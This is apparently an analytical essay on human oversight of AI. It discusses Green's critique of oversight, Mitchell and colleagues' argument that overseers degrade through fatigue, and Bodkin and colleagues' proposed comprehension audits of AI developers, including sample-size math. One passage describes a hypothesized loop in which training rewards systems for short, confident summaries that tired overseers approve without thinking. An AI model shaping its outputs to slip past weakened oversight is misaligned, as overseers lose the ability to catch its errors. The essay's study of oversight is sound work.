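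The case against oversight is strongest for predictions about people, and most of Green's evidence is about these. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will be arrested next year. Overseers should do better when they have something to check an answer against, and Green reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Better design can also help. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that offer a short list of answers, with a guaranteed minimum probability that the right one is on it. If the list has only one answer, the system uses it, and otherwise a person chooses from the list. On some tasks, this makes the joint decisions more accurate.

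Green's second criticism applies less to Article 14 than to policies that rely on oversight alone. The article applies alongside the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, so a supplier cannot meet the law just by adding a reviewer. But the article doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch, and without that measurement nobody will know whether the oversight is effective.

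### When overseeing wears down the overseer

Even people who can oversee a system at first may later lose that ability. Mitchell and colleagues use the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" to sum up their argument about AI agents.

The argument combines the fatigue that makes people approve requests without reading them with the loss of the skill to judge the work. A break can cure the fatigue, but the skill takes much longer to lose and a break doesn't restore it. There is also less evidence of lasting harm from AI. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that finding is little help in predicting whether those people would miss an agent's mistakes.

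Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train AI systems on users' approval. If tired overseers approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training will reward the system for writing such summaries, which make it easier to approve without thinking. The researchers present this as a risk and do not show that it has happened.

Besides rotation and practice, they propose changing the software and the overseer's job. The changes might look like this for an agent that pays a company's invoices.

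| Remedy | How it would work | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment in advance | The overseer decides whether an invoice is genuine before seeing the agent's view | Drifting towards the agent's answer |
| Batches | The agent pays small routine invoices itself and presents related larger ones together | Fatigue from constant requests |
| Questions | Before a large payment, the software asks what evidence would change the overseer's mind | Approval by habit |
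| Planted errors | The company slips in false invoices to see whether the overseer catches them | Loss of attention that nobody notices |
| Separate roles | The overseer gains nothing from quick payment | A motive to approve |

Planted errors are the most useful of these because they supply the evidence Green asks for. If an overseer catches 18 of 20 false invoices in January and 11 of 20 in June, the company knows its oversight has worsened before a real fraud succeeds. But the test covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to plant, and overseers may learn to look for those and neglect others. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use against their staff.

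One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its users results to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, often faster than anyone can follow. This explains why adapting will be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't do it. A more practical difficulty is that users seem to dislike software that makes them think harder, so companies that add these safeguards may lose customers to companies that don't.

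### Questioning the developers

Developers who accept work from AI agents are overseers too. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic said in August 2026 that Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected and approved. A person can do all of that without understanding the result, and programmers now read less of the code they approve. Article 14 does not address this problem, because it concerns the oversight of high-risk systems in use.

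Comprehension audits would test whether a company's teams understand their own work. The auditors should be independent experts with extended access to the company's code, plans and experiments. They choose a "contribution", such as a new training method or a finished experiment. A single contribution may include hundreds of separate code changes. The auditors can select it at random, because it is important, or because of warning signs such as a drop in review comments. They then study it and prepare questions before telling the team that its work was chosen.

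The team gets too little notice to fill gaps in its knowledge. The meeting might last up to 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral thesis defence. Team members can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. At least one team member must be able to explain each important aspect, but no one has to know them all. If the only expert on an important system has left, the people still developing it get about two months to learn it.

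Auditors expect different depths of understanding for different subjects.

| Subject | Understanding required |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and how the team worked | Deep |
| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than is usual in the industry |

The grade is a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. A single critical gap means a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its permission to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Managers may not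 punish individuals for a poor result, since fear would encourage people to bluff.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional audits they drafted with Claude. In one, a team has built software that tests many versions of a model and automatically passes the best one on. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code, people reviewed every change, and the tests passed. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software leaves out any test run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, nobody knows whether one has, and the team fails the audit.

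In the other, an engineer has seen a score swing by six points, repeated the test and reported the second result. The engineer can describe three possible causes but admits having no good reason for leaving out the first result. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous. Bodkin and colleagues want to distinguish between failing to understand one's work and judging it badly, partly so that people have no reason to hide mistakes. This seems sensible, but it means a team can pass an audit and still release a wrong result.

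### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small sample of a company's work, so they need to know how large a sample would reveal a widespread problem. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. The chance that one randomly chosen contribution passes is 1 − f, and the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If the auditors want this to be at least d, they need

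n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f), rounded up.

For a failure rate of 25% and a detection probability of 99%, this is ln(0.01) / ln(0.75), or 16.008, so the auditors need 17 audits. Sixteen would give a detection probability of 98.998%, just short of the target.

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
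| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Seventeen audits a quarter can reliably detect only a severe problem. If 5% of contributions would fail an audit, all 17 would still pass about 42% of the time. If 1% would fail, it would take 459 audits to have a 99% chance of finding a failure, which is more than four years of audits at two a week.

The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they recognised only half, they would need 35 audits instead of 17. Auditors who follow warning signs should find failures sooner, but their results would no longer show how common failures are across the company. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want at least some audits to be random.

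### The exemption for the model itself

No team could pass an audit that required it to explain fully why its model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and exempt model internals from the audit. Other industries also license people, such as nuclear plant operators, based on what they know, but the machines they run follow well-understood principles.

The exemption is unavoidable, but it excludes much of what people most want to know. In Benzon's terms, the audit covers the engine that builds the model but little of the model itself. A team could pass by explaining every line of its training code, even if nobody knew why the resulting model sometimes invents test results. The standard for internals also depends on what is usual in the industry, so it will rise if interpretability improves but could fall if every company comes to rely on AI to study its models.

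Developers still decide which data a model learns from, which answers training rewards, and which version they release. These decisions are worth examining because a mistake in any of them can affect the finished model, where it may be hard to detect and expensive to correct. The fictional team that failed could have learned what its software did with unfinished runs by reading the code, without a theory of neural networks.

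### Cost, rehearsed answers and competition

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with two full-time auditors and about 22 audits, in which failures would not halt anything. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's (roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit), not counting the time to train the auditors and give them access. A large AI company could easily support a pilot of this size, but qualified, independent experts may be hard to find.

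To pass the audits, staff would have to spend more time understanding what their AI agents produce before accepting it. This would take longer than the audit meetings themselves and give up some of the speed that made the agents attractive. Bodkin and colleagues would regard this extra effort as the purpose of the audits, but their cost estimate leaves it out.

Teams might also rehearse for audits, although they would at least learn more about their code by doing so. The short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and limits on AI are meant to prevent this, and team members have to say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Follow-up questions are probably the best defence, because explaining something step by step exposes gaps in what people thought they knew, as Rozenblit and Keil found. Auditors will find it harder to establish *when* someone learned an answer, and will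 have to rely on records from the time.

Some researchers would object that people no longer need to understand the work if other AI systems can check it. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, and that companies should keep people involved until someone makes a strong case that the work is safe without them. Their answer is convincing for work with vague aims, such as deciding what a model should learn, but less so for code with an exact specification, where a proof checker may be more reliable than a developer who can explain the code.

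The hardest objection to answer concerns competition. A company that halts a release because its staff can't explain a component may see a rival release something that the rival's staff understand no better. Auditors who depend on a company for access or income will also hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to employees', which would make audits practical. However, neither company has promised to let evaluators test what its staff understand. Bodkin and colleagues concede that the best protection would be a law requiring audits of all competing companies, by auditors the companies do not choose.
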